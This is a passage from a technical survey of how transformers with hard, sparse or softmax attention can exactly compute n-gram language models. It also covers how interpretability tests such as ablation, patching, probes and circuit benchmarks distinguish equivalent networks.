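The table compares six networks for the eight-symbol history. T is the length of the string. The first four networks use whole-number position codes. All six also need the large read-out, with at least one unit for every possible history.

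| Network | Heads per layer | Layers | Positions the heads read | Position code | Bits per entry grow as | Main place of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per position | 7 | 1 | 1 to 7 back | j and j² | log T | attention, all at once |
| One symbol per layer | 1 | 7 | always 1 back | j and j² | log T | attention, symbol by symbol |
| Doubling | 1 | 3 | 1, then 2, then 4 back | j and j² | log T | attention, in growing blocks |
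| Two heads, two layers | 2 | 2 | 1 and 2, then 3 and 6 back | j and j² | log T | attention, in blocks of three |
| Averaging with digits | 1 | 1 | the last eight, equally | j and 10⁻ʲ | T | eight decoding layers in the feed-forward network |
| Averaging with rotating slots | 1 | 1 | the last eight, equally | j and j mod 8 | log T | a read-out with eight units per history |

### Trivial and algorithmic differences

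Two sets of weights can differ and still implement the same mechanism. A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 1 and 2 doesn't change the layer's output. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys also leaves every attention score unchanged.

A less obvious change is to rotate the residual stream. We multiply every vector in it by a rotation matrix and adjust all the matrices that read from it or write to it. The individual entries now look entirely different, and a slot is no longer a group of entries but a group of directions. Yet every score, attention weight and ReLU unit has the same value as before. (This holds for the transformers here, which have no layer normalization.)

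All these changes preserve what each position holds after each layer. This suggests that two networks with the same number of layers differ only trivially if, after every layer, an invertible linear map turns the vectors of one into those of the other. Networks of different depth can at least be compared layer by layer. After two layers, position 20 holds four symbols in the doubling network and three in the network that copies one symbol per layer. The fourth symbol cannot be computed from the other three, so the two networks use different algorithms.

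Even the same set of offsets allows several algorithms. The doubling network could read 4, 2 and 1 places back instead of 1, 2 and 4. It would end up with the same eight symbols, since every number from 0 to 7 is a sum of some of these offsets. But after the first layer, position 20 would hold symbols 20 and 16 rather than 20 and 19.

Some cases are borderline, such as moving the two heads of the one-layer 4-gram network into successive layers. The heads still fetch the same symbols from the same positions, and the only difference is that they do it one after the other instead of at the same time. Whether this counts as a second mechanism depends on whether the order of the steps matters to the person asking.

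### Sparse attention

Everything so far has relied on hard attention, which language models in practice do not use. Sparse attention is closer to what they use, and Theorem 4.1 of Svete and Cotterell states that every n-gram model has a weakly equivalent transformer with sparse attention, one layer and n−1 heads.

The proof uses a lemma that sparsemax puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position if its score is at least 1 above every other score. Sparsemax computes the weights by subtracting a threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero, with the threshold set so that the weights sum to 1. In the earlier example, with scores of 0, 1, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 0.75. If the highest score leads by at least 1, the threshold is exactly 1 below it, so only that position gets a positive weight.

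The score −|j − (t−h)| has this lead at any length, but scores from the bounded unit vectors u(m) in the first construction don't. For "abba", the five positions get scores between 0.9885 and 1, which sparsemax turns into weights between 0.19 and 0.21, so the head would return almost a plain average of all the symbols. Svete and Cotterell therefore use unbounded position codes for this theorem, and they expect a sparse construction with bounded codes to be difficult.

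They also expect the layered networks and the single averaging head to work with sparse attention. A short calculation confirms this for the averaging head. The n−1 positions in the history tie for the highest score, and all other positions score at least 1 less. The threshold is 1/(n−1) below the highest score, so each position in the history gets a weight of 1/(n−1) and every other position gets 0.

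### The shrinking gap and softmax

How close softmax comes to hard attention depends on the gap between the highest score and the next one. For the unit vectors, the earlier estimate of this gap, 1/(8t³), follows from the angles between them. The first entry of u(m) is 1/√m, so the sine of the vector's angle with the second axis is also 1/√m. For large m, the angle itself is close to 1/√m.

The vectors u(t) and u(t+1) therefore differ in angle by about

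$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1}} \approx \frac{1}{2t^{3/2}}.$$

Their inner product is cos δ, which is about 1 − δ²/2. The gap to the neighbouring position is therefore

$$1 - \cos\delta \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2} \approx \frac{1}{8t^3}.$$

For the right position to get 99 percent of the weight, its two neighbours must each score about 5.3 lower. The network would have to multiply its scores by 5.3 · 8t³, which is about 42 million at t = 100 and 42 billion at t = 1,000, so any fixed factor becomes too small once the string is long enough.

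This is an instance of a general obstacle that Michael Hahn proved in 2020 and that Yang and colleagues discuss in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*. It applies to transformers with soft attention, parameters that do not depend on the input length, bounded position codes, and position-wise operations whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in their input. In such a transformer, changing one input symbol changes the result by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. For a single head, this is because no position can have a weight greater than e²ᴮ/t if all the scores lie between −B and B.

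In the 4-gram example, by contrast, changing the oldest symbol of the history from b to a can lower P(a) from 0.7 to 0.3, however long the string is. No softmax transformer with all four properties can reproduce this drop at every string length.

Svete and Cotterell conjecture that soft attention can at least approximate language models whose average string length is finite. In later work on learning, Svete and colleagues suggest that being able to ignore irrelevant symbols completely, which softmax cannot do, could be an advantage.

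The average string length should matter because errors add up over a string. If a softmax network gets the logarithm of each next-symbol probability right to within δ at every position, its error for the logarithm of the whole string's probability is at most δ times the number of predictions. In the 4-gram example, a string ends with probability 0.1 at every step, so the network makes ten predictions on average, including the one for EOS, and the expected error is at most 10δ. This argument requires that the error per symbol not grow with the length of the string, so it does not apply to the unit vectors with a fixed factor.

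### Exact equivalence with softmax

Softmax attention can compute n-gram models exactly. Yang and colleagues list four ways around Hahn's obstacle, each of which drops one of its assumptions. A network can multiply its scores by a factor that grows with input length (temperature scaling), round intermediate results, use layer normalization, or use position codes that grow without limit.

The last of these is enough here. One of their lemmas covers scores that fall by at least γ with every step away from the right position. If the values lie between −1 and 1, the outputs of softmax and hard attention then differ by at most 4e^(−γ), regardless of the length. For γ = 3 the difference is less than 0.2. A feed-forward network can remove an error of this size completely, because it knows that the correct entry is either 0 or 1:

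$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac{1}{4}) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac{3}{4}).$$

This function returns exactly 0 for every x up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for every x from 3/4 on.

In the earlier "abba" example, the head that looks two places back from the end has scores of 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 with the whole-number code. Multiplying by 3 gives 15, 24, 27, 24 and 15. Softmax then assigns about 0.91 to position 3, which holds a b, and 0.045 to each of its neighbours, an a and another b. The head therefore returns about 0.955 for b and 0.045 for a, and the function f rounds these to exactly 1 and 0. If the other head works the same way, P(a) is exactly 0.7 with the rounding and about 0.67 without it.

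Yang and colleagues state their result for formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at the current position or the one before. Any particular history can be written as such a formula. The formula for b, b, a is true when the current symbol is a and the two before it are both b. They prove that a softmax transformer can compute the truth value of every such formula exactly, using position codes that mark odd and even positions and contain the square of the position. Combined with Svete and Cotterell's read-out, this gives a weakly equivalent softmax transformer for any n-gram model. The construction needs unbounded position codes and exact arithmetic, but its attention is ordinary softmax.

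For hard-attention transformers in general, Yang and colleagues prove only an approximation. If the smallest gap at length n is γ(n), the scores need a factor that grows at most as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(n)}\log\frac{n}{\gamma(n)},$$

provided that the input vectors grow no faster than some power of n. For the unit vectors this comes to t³ log t, in line with the calculation above. The bound also hides a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers, since each layer can amplify the errors of the one before. The seven-layer copying network would be more exposed to this than the three-layer one. But both keep their symbols in slots of 0s and 1s, and they can round after every layer, so the errors need not accumulate.

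The averaging head with digits is the most fragile. Positions before the history should have no weight, but softmax leaks some to them, and their values are larger because 10⁻ʲ is larger for smaller j. The symbol just before the history has ten times the value of the oldest symbol in it. The leakage must stay well below 10^(−(n−1)) to protect the last decimal place, so the factor on the scores must grow in proportion to n, though not with the length of the string. The version with rotating slots tolerates much larger errors because all its symbols have the same size.

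### Low precision

On a physical computer, rounding can turn very small softmax weights into exact zeros, which helps softmax act as hard attention. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) calculates that, with p-bit arithmetic and a smallest gap of γ between scores, softmax acts as hard attention on all inputs of at least 2^(p/γ) symbols. For an input of length N, this condition is the same as N^(−γ) ≤ 2^(−p), as expected if the scores grow with the logarithm of the length. With eight bits and a gap of 1, the threshold is 256 symbols.

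But rounding also limits position codes such as j², which need more digits as j grows. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid such codes by writing each position as a binary number, with one vector entry per digit, and keeping all entries of the residual stream at −1, 0 or 1. Longer inputs then require longer vectors instead of more precise entries.

They bound the total difference between softmax and hard attention weights by

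$$2n\,e^{-\beta},$$

where n is here the number of positions and β is the gap between the highest score and the next one. Multiplying both the query and the key matrix by c multiplies β by c². Suppose, for illustration, that a code has 20 digits, each written as +1 or −1. This is enough for about a million positions. Two equal codes have an inner product of 20, and two different ones have at most 18. After division by √20 the gap is about 0.45, and with c = 6 it is about 16. The bound on the error is then 0.21, small enough to round away. The unit-vector code would need a c of about 6,500 for just 100 positions.

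In general, Brösamle and Eckstein prove that c only has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the maximum length. To handle rounding of the attention weights as well, they add a layer after each attention step that moves every entry back to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. They calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ symbols. They also note that the same rounding can make earlier constructions with logarithmic precision fail on short inputs, even in 32-bit arithmetic. However, the size of their network depends on a maximum length. Such a network can match an n-gram model on all strings up to that length, which falls short of weak equivalence.

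Their experiments suggest that precision doesn't limit trained networks either. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a long search. Models with six layers failed on the longest searches, and switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. Increasing the depth to eight layers fixed the failures. This is a single task, and it is weak evidence about n-gram models.

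### Transformers without position codes

All the softmax constructions above depend on position codes. Without them, the arrangements of heads and layers are no longer interchangeable, and the difference between hard and soft attention starts to matter.

In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) study transformers with hard attention that selects the rightmost position when several tie. These transformers have no position codes, and their mask hides the current position as well as later ones. The paper proves that, as language models, they are equivalent to counter-free automata. An automaton is counter-free if, for some number k, reading any string k times from any state leads to the same state as reading it k+1 times. An n-gram model corresponds to an automaton whose state is the last n−1 symbols. After n−1 repetitions of any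 string, another repetition leaves these symbols unchanged, so the automaton for every n-gram model is counter-free.

The network that copies one symbol per layer works in this setting without any changes. If all positions have the same score, the head selects the last visible one, which is the previous position. A one-layer network, however, fails no matter how many heads it has. In both "abba" and "aaba", the current symbol is a and the previous one is b. Without position codes, the scores in the first layer depend only on the symbols, and both strings have the same set of earlier symbols. Every head therefore returns the same result for both strings, so the network gives the same P(a), but the correct values are 0.7 and 0.3.

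Soft attention is even more limited. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) considers softmax transformers with fixed precision, again without position codes and with a mask that hides the current position. These transformers can compute exactly the properties expressible in a logic whose only temporal operator means that something was true at some earlier position. This operator cannot single out the position immediately before.

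Yang and colleagues use this to show that no such transformer can generate exactly the strings that consist of repetitions of "aab". The next symbol in these strings depends only on the last two. For example, "aa" must be followed by "b", and "ba" by "a". A trigram model can therefore generate the strings, and hard attention with the same mask can reproduce that model, but fixed-precision softmax attention cannot.

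Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of formal languages. When the theory predicted that transformers could recognize a language, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on strings longer than those in training. On the languages it predicted they could not recognize, they kept making mistakes, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

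## What interpretability tests report on equivalent networks

Three of the networks described above compute the 4-gram model over a and b exactly. The two-head network reads one and two positions back in a single layer, the copying network reads the previous position in each of two layers, and the single-head network averages the last three positions and decodes the digits. All three end in the same read-out of eight AND units.

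Equivalent networks give every string the same probability, so telling them apart requires looking inside them. The results below come from applying four common tests by hand to Svete and Cotterell's constructions, with the head numbering corrected as described earlier. They are not published findings, since Svete and Cotterell ran no experiments on the constructions.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to itself and the others. At the last position of "abba", position 5, the two heads of the two-head network put all their weight on positions 4 and 3. Both heads of the copying network put it all on position 4, so neither map links position 5 to position 3. The single head divides its weight equally among positions 3, 4 and 5.

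The attention maps differ, but they don't determine what a network computes. The attention weights depend only on position and are the same for every string of a given length. If we replaced the 4-gram model's output matrix with one that ignores the oldest symbol, we would get a trigram model with the same attention maps. The maps don't determine the mechanism either, since the single-head network that uses decimal digits and the one that uses rotating slots have identical maps.

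Combining the attention maps of several layers helps a little. In the copying network, position 5 attends to position 4 in layer 2, and position 4 attends to position 3 in layer 1, so information could travel from position 3 to position 5. But the maps don't show whether it does. If layer 2 copied slot 1 instead of slot 2, the maps would be the same, but position 5 would receive the middle symbol twice and never receive the oldest one.

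Barez and colleagues recount that attention maps became popular soon after transformers appeared, and that critics then questioned whether attention was enough to explain a model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also says it is unclear whether a strong attention weight reliably indicates a causal connection to the output.

### Zero ablation

If we set the output of head 2 to zero, slot 3 is empty. Each AND unit then matches at most two of its three symbols, so all eight units return 0. Multiplying the output matrix by this vector of zeros gives three equal numbers, so softmax assigns a probability of 1/3 each to a, b and EOS.

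The same happens when we zero any of the other heads. Zeroing head 1 empties slot 2. In the copying network, zeroing layer 2 empties slot 3, and zeroing layer 1 empties both slots. In the single-head network, zeroing the head makes all digits 0, provided the normalization step leaves a zero vector unchanged. Removing any head from any of the three networks lowers P(a) from 0.7 to 1/3 after "abba" and raises it from 0.2 to 1/3 after "aaab". Zero ablation correctly shows that every head is needed, but it cannot distinguish the three networks.

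The reason lies in the read-out. The alternative read-out described earlier computes k as a weighted sum, so an empty slot counts as an a. With that read-out, P(a) after "abba" is 0.5 without head 1 and 0.3 without head 2. It is 0.1 without layer 1 of the copying network, 0.3 without layer 2, and 0.1 without the single head. The heads do what they did before, and the intact networks compute the same function, but the ablation results are completely different.

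Mean ablation gives a third set of results. If a and b are equally common, the average content of a slot is one half for each symbol. With the AND read-out, replacing the output of head 1 with its mean makes the units for b, b, a and b, a, a return 0.5 each. The network then blends two rows of the table, and P(a) is about 0.61. Replacing the output of head 2 instead gives a P(a) of about 0.51. In the copying network, ablating layer 1 affects two slots, so the matches of a unit add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. No unit is then active, and P(a) is 1/3.

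### Activation patching

For activation patching, let "abba" be the clean input, with P(a) = 0.7, and "aaab" the corrupted one, with P(a) = 0.2. These histories differ in all three symbols, unlike the pair in the earlier example. This is useful because each row of the table has a different P(a), so we can tell from the output exactly which history reached the read-out.

| Network | Activation taken from "aaab" | History at the read-out | P(a) |
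|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head | head 1, position 5 | b a a | 0.5 |
| Two-head | head 2, position 5 | a b a | 0.3 |
| Two-head | both heads, position 4 | b b a | 0.7 |
| Copying | layer 1, position 5 | b a a | 0.5 |
| Copying | layer 1, position 4 | a b a | 0.3 |
| Copying | layer 1, all positions | a a a | 0.1 |
| Copying | layer 2, position 5 | a b a | 0.3 |
| Single-head | the head, position 5 | a a b | 0.2 |

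Head 1 of the two-head network fetches the middle symbol, which is "a" in "aaab". The oldest symbol, "b", and the newest, "a", still come from the clean run. The read-out receives "b", "a", "a", so k = 4 and P(a) = 0.5.

Patching layer 1 of the copying network at position 5 has the same effect. Layer 2 runs after the patch, but it reads position 4, where slot 2 still holds the clean b from position 3. If we patch layer 1 at all positions, slot 2 at position 4 holds an a instead, and layer 2 copies this a to position 5. The oldest and middle symbols are then both a, and P(a) drops to 0.1.

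The single head supplies the entire history, including the newest symbol, so patching it produces the corrupted output, 0.2. If the head read only the two earlier positions and the newest symbol stayed in the residual stream, the result would be 0.1, as when we patch both heads of the two-head network at position 5. A value of 0.2 therefore means that the newest symbol passes through attention, but it doesn't establish that the network has only one head.

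The patches at position 4 are the most informative. The two-head network has no second layer that could carry a change from position 4 to position 5, so P(a) stays at 0.7. In the copying network, position 4 relays the oldest symbol, and P(a) falls to 0.3.

This test even distinguishes networks with equal numbers of heads and layers. In the two-layer network that fetches the oldest symbol directly, layer 1 reads position 4 and layer 2 reads position 3. Patching its first layer at position 4 leaves P(a) at 0.7, and patching it at all positions gives 0.5. In the copying network, the same patches give 0.3 and 0.1. The two networks hold exactly the same symbols in the same slots after every layer, so no method that only compares their vectors on ordinary inputs can tell them apart. The layer-by-layer comparison suggested earlier therefore misses some differences in mechanism.

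Only changes to intermediate results can distinguish weakly equivalent networks. Patching an input vector is equivalent to changing the input. For example, replacing the vector at position 3 with the one from "aaab" changes the input to "aaba", for which every weakly equivalent network must output P(a) = 0.3.

Automated tools often miss differences between positions because they sum a component's effects across them. Suppose we patch activations from "abab" into a clean run on "aaba". In the copying network, patching layer 1 at position 5 lowers P(a) by 0.2, and patching it at position 4 raises P(a) by 0.4. These effects sum to only +0.2, half the effect of layer 2, although layer 1 carries two of the three symbols.

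Haklay and colleagues measured such cancellation in GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model. They ranked its internal connections twice, once keeping the signs of the effects and once ignoring them. The two lists of the most important one percent differed in 17.1 percent of their entries, compared with 3.9 percent when the same method ran on different subsets of the data. To avoid the cancellation, they scored each connection separately at each position. On a task about comparing years, they found circuits that were about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

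### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. Here the property is whether a particular symbol of the history is a or b. If all eight histories are equally common, the best possible probes at the last position have the following accuracies, where 50 percent is chance.

| Activations | Newest symbol | Middle symbol | Oldest symbol |
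|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head network, after attention | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying network, after layer 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Copying network, after layer 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-head network, output of the head | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Single-head network, after decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The single head outputs one number for a and one for b. After normalization they always add up to 0.111, so the probe effectively has only one input. For the history b, b, a, the number for b is 0.110. The oldest symbol is b exactly when this number is at least 0.1, which a linear probe can easily learn. The middle symbol is b for the values 0.010, 0.011, 0.110 and 0.111, but a for 0.100 and 0.101, which lie in between. No single threshold separates the two groups, and the best one classifies six of the eight histories correctly. The best threshold for the newest symbol classifies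 five correctly.

The head retains all the information about the two most recent symbols, and the network's decoding layers recover it perfectly. A researcher who saw only these accuracies might wrongly conclude that most of it was lost. With rotating slots, a probe works perfectly on strings of one length, but no single linear probe works on all lengths because the symbols' slots change with the length.

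Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a network uses information because a probe can find it. In the trigram model with the replaced output matrix, a probe still finds the oldest symbol with perfect accuracy, although the output no longer depends on it. Barez and colleagues urge care about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network.

### How far "no canonical way" holds

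The calculations for attention maps support Svete and Cotterell's view that there is "no canonical way" to recognize an n-gram model from individual components. Networks that compute the same n-gram model can have different maps, and networks can share the same maps while computing different models. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues also warn against relying on single components in a 2023 paper that Svete and Cotterell cite.

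The conclusion is weaker for interventions. A patch changes only one component, but its effect on the output depends on all later computation. One patch is not enough to distinguish the networks, since patching the middle symbol at the last position gives 0.5 in both the two-head and the copying network. A few more patches at different positions distinguish all the networks in the table. They do not distinguish the single-head network with digits from the one with rotating slots, because swapping the head's whole output gives 0.2 in both. Distinguishing those two would require patching parts of the head's output or the feed-forward layers.

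No finite number of input-output tests can prove that a network computes an n-gram model, because the claim covers infinitely many strings, but knowing how the network works can make a proof possible. Suppose an analysis of the weights proves that each position receives information only from the last three symbols, and that the read-out works the same way at every position. Then eight strings, one for each history, are enough to check the whole table. This analysis is easy for these constructions because the scores follow a simple formula. Trained networks have no such formula, and patching only covers the strings tested.

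### Two kinds of non-uniqueness

The constructions are an example of many networks computing the same function. An experiment can still determine how a particular network computes it. For example, an experiment on the copying network can show that it relays the oldest symbol through position 4.

Sun and Toneva (2026) studied equivalent networks for a different function in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They hand-wrote six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four do this by sorting the list and two by counting. They generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same mechanism. All the variants were at least 96 percent accurate. They tested how well linear maps could convert one network's internal vectors into another's.

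Variants of the same mechanism were almost indistinguishable by this measure. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting mechanisms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting mechanisms. The method therefore detects large differences between mechanisms without requiring anyone to describe them first. But two networks can compute identical vectors by different routes, as the copying network and its direct two-layer counterpart do.

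The harder problem is that many explanations can fit one network. Suppose we add a third head to the two-head network that, like head 2, reads two positions back and writes to slot 3, and we let the feed-forward network cap every entry at 1. Head 1 together with either head 2 or head 3 now reproduces the full output. If we define an explanation as a smallest set of heads that reproduces the output, this network has two, and repeating the test will not decide between them. This failure of identifiability comes from the definition as much as from the network. Exhaustive searches have found many such cases in small networks, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ambiguity in pretrained ones.

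### Benchmarks with known mechanisms

To test whether interpretability tools identify a network's mechanism correctly, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. One source is Tracr, which compiles programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to those of attention heads and feed-forward networks. The compiled networks, like the n-gram constructions, look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the compiled networks' weights and activations are zero, so a tool that works on them might fail on other networks.

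Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to imitate the compiled ones internally. They assigned each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one, patched both in the same way during training, and penalized any difference in the outputs. Components outside the intended circuit could still influence the result, so they added a second penalty for any change in the output caused by patching one of those components. The benchmark contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

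In the finished networks, mean-ablating components outside the circuit had no effect, but zero-ablating some of them did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, and add that zero ablation is considered unreliable. The training method plausibly explains the difference, because it lets components outside the circuit add a constant to the computation, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves.

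Five tools for finding circuits were also compared on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections one by one if patching them has little effect, did clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. EAP-IG, which estimates effects from averaged gradients, did about as well as ACDC, but its simpler predecessor, EAP, did poorly.

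More recently, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, added eight networks to the benchmark and used the known circuits to train a neural network to recognize which connections belong to a circuit. On 16 cases it had not seen, its median score was 0.946, where the score is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. This is a good result but not exact recovery, since a few false connections can still rank near the top when false connections greatly outnumber true ones. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such artificial networks because they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

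After finding the right components, researchers must also explain what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models 84 circuits from the benchmark and asked them to explain the role of each of the 163 components. The models could run their own experiments, including ablation and patching. The best one chose the right role from five options for 79 percent of the components, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common role. The best score for descriptions in the models' own words was only 0.59 out of 1, although one model identified the overall task in 83 percent of cases. The stronger models usually began with reasonable hypotheses but failed more often when they had to design and run the tests.

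The score used to choose the best circuit can be misleading. Tools usually rate a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely its output matches the full network's when the tool replaces all signals from outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the known circuits of ten benchmark networks and swapped some of their connections for others. They then checked whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size also matched the network's answers more often on new inputs.

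When Geng and colleagues replaced signals from outside a circuit with those from another input, the worse of two edited circuits scored better on faithfulness in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs, depending on the network. When they used zeros instead, the range was 8.4 to 70.2 percent. In one network, using zeros gave the worse circuit the better score in 71.7 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. These worse circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they outscored.

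Some of the smaller errors may be harmless. Faithfulness compares whole probability distributions, while the check on new inputs counts matching answers, so they can rank circuits of similar quality differently. A gap of 61 points is too large to explain this way. Geng and colleagues attribute it to the replaced signals, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact network. They selected 50 persistent errors from the benchmark networks and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuit, which reversed the wrong preference in 47 cases. However, they tried up to 50 random sets of signals per case, so the result shows that these conditions can cause the errors, but not which signals are responsible.

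In their data, 30 runs of EAP-IG on one benchmark network produced 30 different circuits of the same size, which on average matched the network's answers 100 percent of the time. The known circuit in this comparison includes every outgoing connection of its components, even unnecessary ones, so many of the 30 may differ only in connections that do not matter. Still, matching the answers was not enough to single out one circuit, even in a network built around a known mechanism.

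In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction from Tracr, rewriting a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program. They then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. For small transformers that also work on strings longer than those in training, this often yields a simple, readable program. Such a program describes the whole network, so it could directly reveal a copying network or a two-head network. But more than one program can be sufficient, as two different programs would be for the network with the redundant head.

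## Constructions and training for n-gram statistics counted in the prompt

The networks described so far store one n-gram table in their weights. This cannot work if every prompt comes from a different n-gram model that the network has never seen. The network then has to estimate the probabilities from the prompt, by finding earlier occurrences of the current history and counting what came next. An in-context n-gram model is a network whose weights contain this counting procedure instead of a table.

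Papers on this task write k for the length of the history, so from here on k = n−1, and k no longer stands for a row of the example table. For a prompt $x_1 \dots x_T$, the estimated probability that y comes next is

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{\#\{i : x_i = y \text{ and } x_{i-k} \dots x_{i-1} = x_{T-k+1} \dots x_T\}}{\#\{i : x_{i-k} \dots x_{i-1} = x_{T-k+1} \dots x_T\}}$$

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) calls this the conditional k-gram model. Take k = 2 and the prompt "abbabaabbab". The current history is "ab", which also occurs at positions 1–2, 4–5 and 7–8, followed by b, a and b. The estimate is therefore 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. If the history had never occurred before, the estimate would be 0/0, which is undefined.

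Most experiments on this task draw each row of the table uniformly at random from all possible lists of probabilities. The best prediction then adds 1 to the count of every symbol, which here gives 2/5 for a and 3/5 for b. Once the history has occurred many times, the added counts hardly matter.

### Induction heads

For k = 1, the attention head that does the matching is called an induction head. In the basic task, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the current symbol is A, the previous A was followed by B, and the network should predict B. In some papers the target is the symbol after the most recent A, and in others it is the average over all earlier A's, which is the conditional 1-gram model. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) calls heads that compute this average "statistical".

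The usual construction has two layers. In the first, every position copies the symbol before it. In the second, the head at the last position attends to the positions whose copy matches the current symbol. It then retrieves the symbols at those positions, which are the ones that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without a feed-forward network. The first layer needs only information about positions, and the second needs only to compare symbols.

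A k-th-order induction head does the same for longer histories. By Rajaraman and colleagues' definition, its attention from the last position to position i is greatest exactly when the k symbols before i equal the last k symbols of the prompt. In the example, such a head puts a third of its weight on each of positions 3, 6 and 9, which hold b, a and b. The average of their one-hot vectors is already the estimate, 1/3 and 2/3. (The proofs use this average directly as the output. A final softmax would require its logarithm.)

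All the constructions below end in such a head. They differ in how each position obtains the symbols before it and in how the head compares k symbols at once.

### One slot for each symbol

The most direct method gives the first layer k heads, which read 1 to k places back and write to separate slots. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, describe such a network, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove a version of the same result. The second layer's score is the number of slots that match:

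$$s_{Ti} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} [\,x_{i-j} = x_{T-j+1}\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the symbols are equal and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the score by a large number leaves almost no weight on positions that match in fewer than k slots.

Counting n-grams in the prompt takes k heads, because every position must hold its own symbol and the k before it. The stored-table construction needed only k−1 heads, but it also needed an enormous read-out, which this one avoids. For k = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the vector at each position has 250,004 entries.

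As before, using more heads per layer can reduce the number of layers needed. Each position needs k+1 symbols, which L layers with H heads each can collect if $(H+1)^L \ge k+1$. One more layer does the matching, so with one head per layer the total is $1 + \lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers. Rajaraman and colleagues' theorem gives one layer fewer, apparently because it leaves out the matching layer. For k = 1 it would allow a single layer, which the lower bound described below rules out for long prompts.

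They also show that this trade-off is nearly optimal for networks without feed-forward layers or layer normalization. Suppose attention in every layer except the last depends only on positions. If the product of $H_\ell + 1$ over those layers is at most k−2, the last layer cannot form a k-th-order induction head. A two-layer network of this type therefore needs at least k−2 heads in its first layer, and k heads are enough.

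### Storing the order in one vector

Feed-forward layers and layer normalization remove this limit. Rajaraman and colleagues use them to build a three-layer network with one head per layer that works for every k. Its heads attend to a whole window at once, like Svete and Cotterell's averaging head, but here the attention weights encode the order of the symbols. If the position i places back has the score i·log 3, softmax gives it a weight proportional to $3^i$.

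This is the version in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), whereas Rajaraman and colleagues use powers of 2. With $e_x$ for the one-hot vector of the symbol x, the network computes two vectors at each position:

$$u_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}}, \qquad v_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^{i-1} e_{x_{n-i}}, \qquad C = 1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k-1}.$$

The vector $u_n$ encodes the k symbols up to and including position n, and $v_n$ encodes the k symbols before position n. Both give the oldest symbol the largest weight. Different histories give different vectors, because each symbol's entry, multiplied by C, is a number whose base-3 digits mark the positions where that symbol occurs.

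The last layer has to find the positions i where $v_i = u_T$. The inner product of $v_i$ and $u_T$ can fail as a score for this. In the example, k = 2, C = 4, and the current history a, b gives $u_T$ = (0.75, 0.25), where the first entry is for a. The four possible histories compare with $u_T$ as follows.

| History before position i (older, newer) | $v_i$ | Inner product with $u_T$ | Cosine similarity |
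|---|---|---|---|
| a b | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.625 | 1 |
| a a | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.949 |
| b a | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| b b | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.316 |

The wrong history, a, a, would have the largest inner product because its vector is longer. Cosine similarity is the inner product after rescaling both vectors to length 1, so it depends only on their directions. The entries of u and v always add up to 1, so two of these vectors with the same direction are equal, and the cosine similarity reaches 1 only for the correct history. Layer normalization can do the rescaling. It normally subtracts the mean of the entries first, but the construction appends to each vector its negative, which makes the mean zero, so this subtraction has no effect.

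### From three layers to two, and from two heads to one

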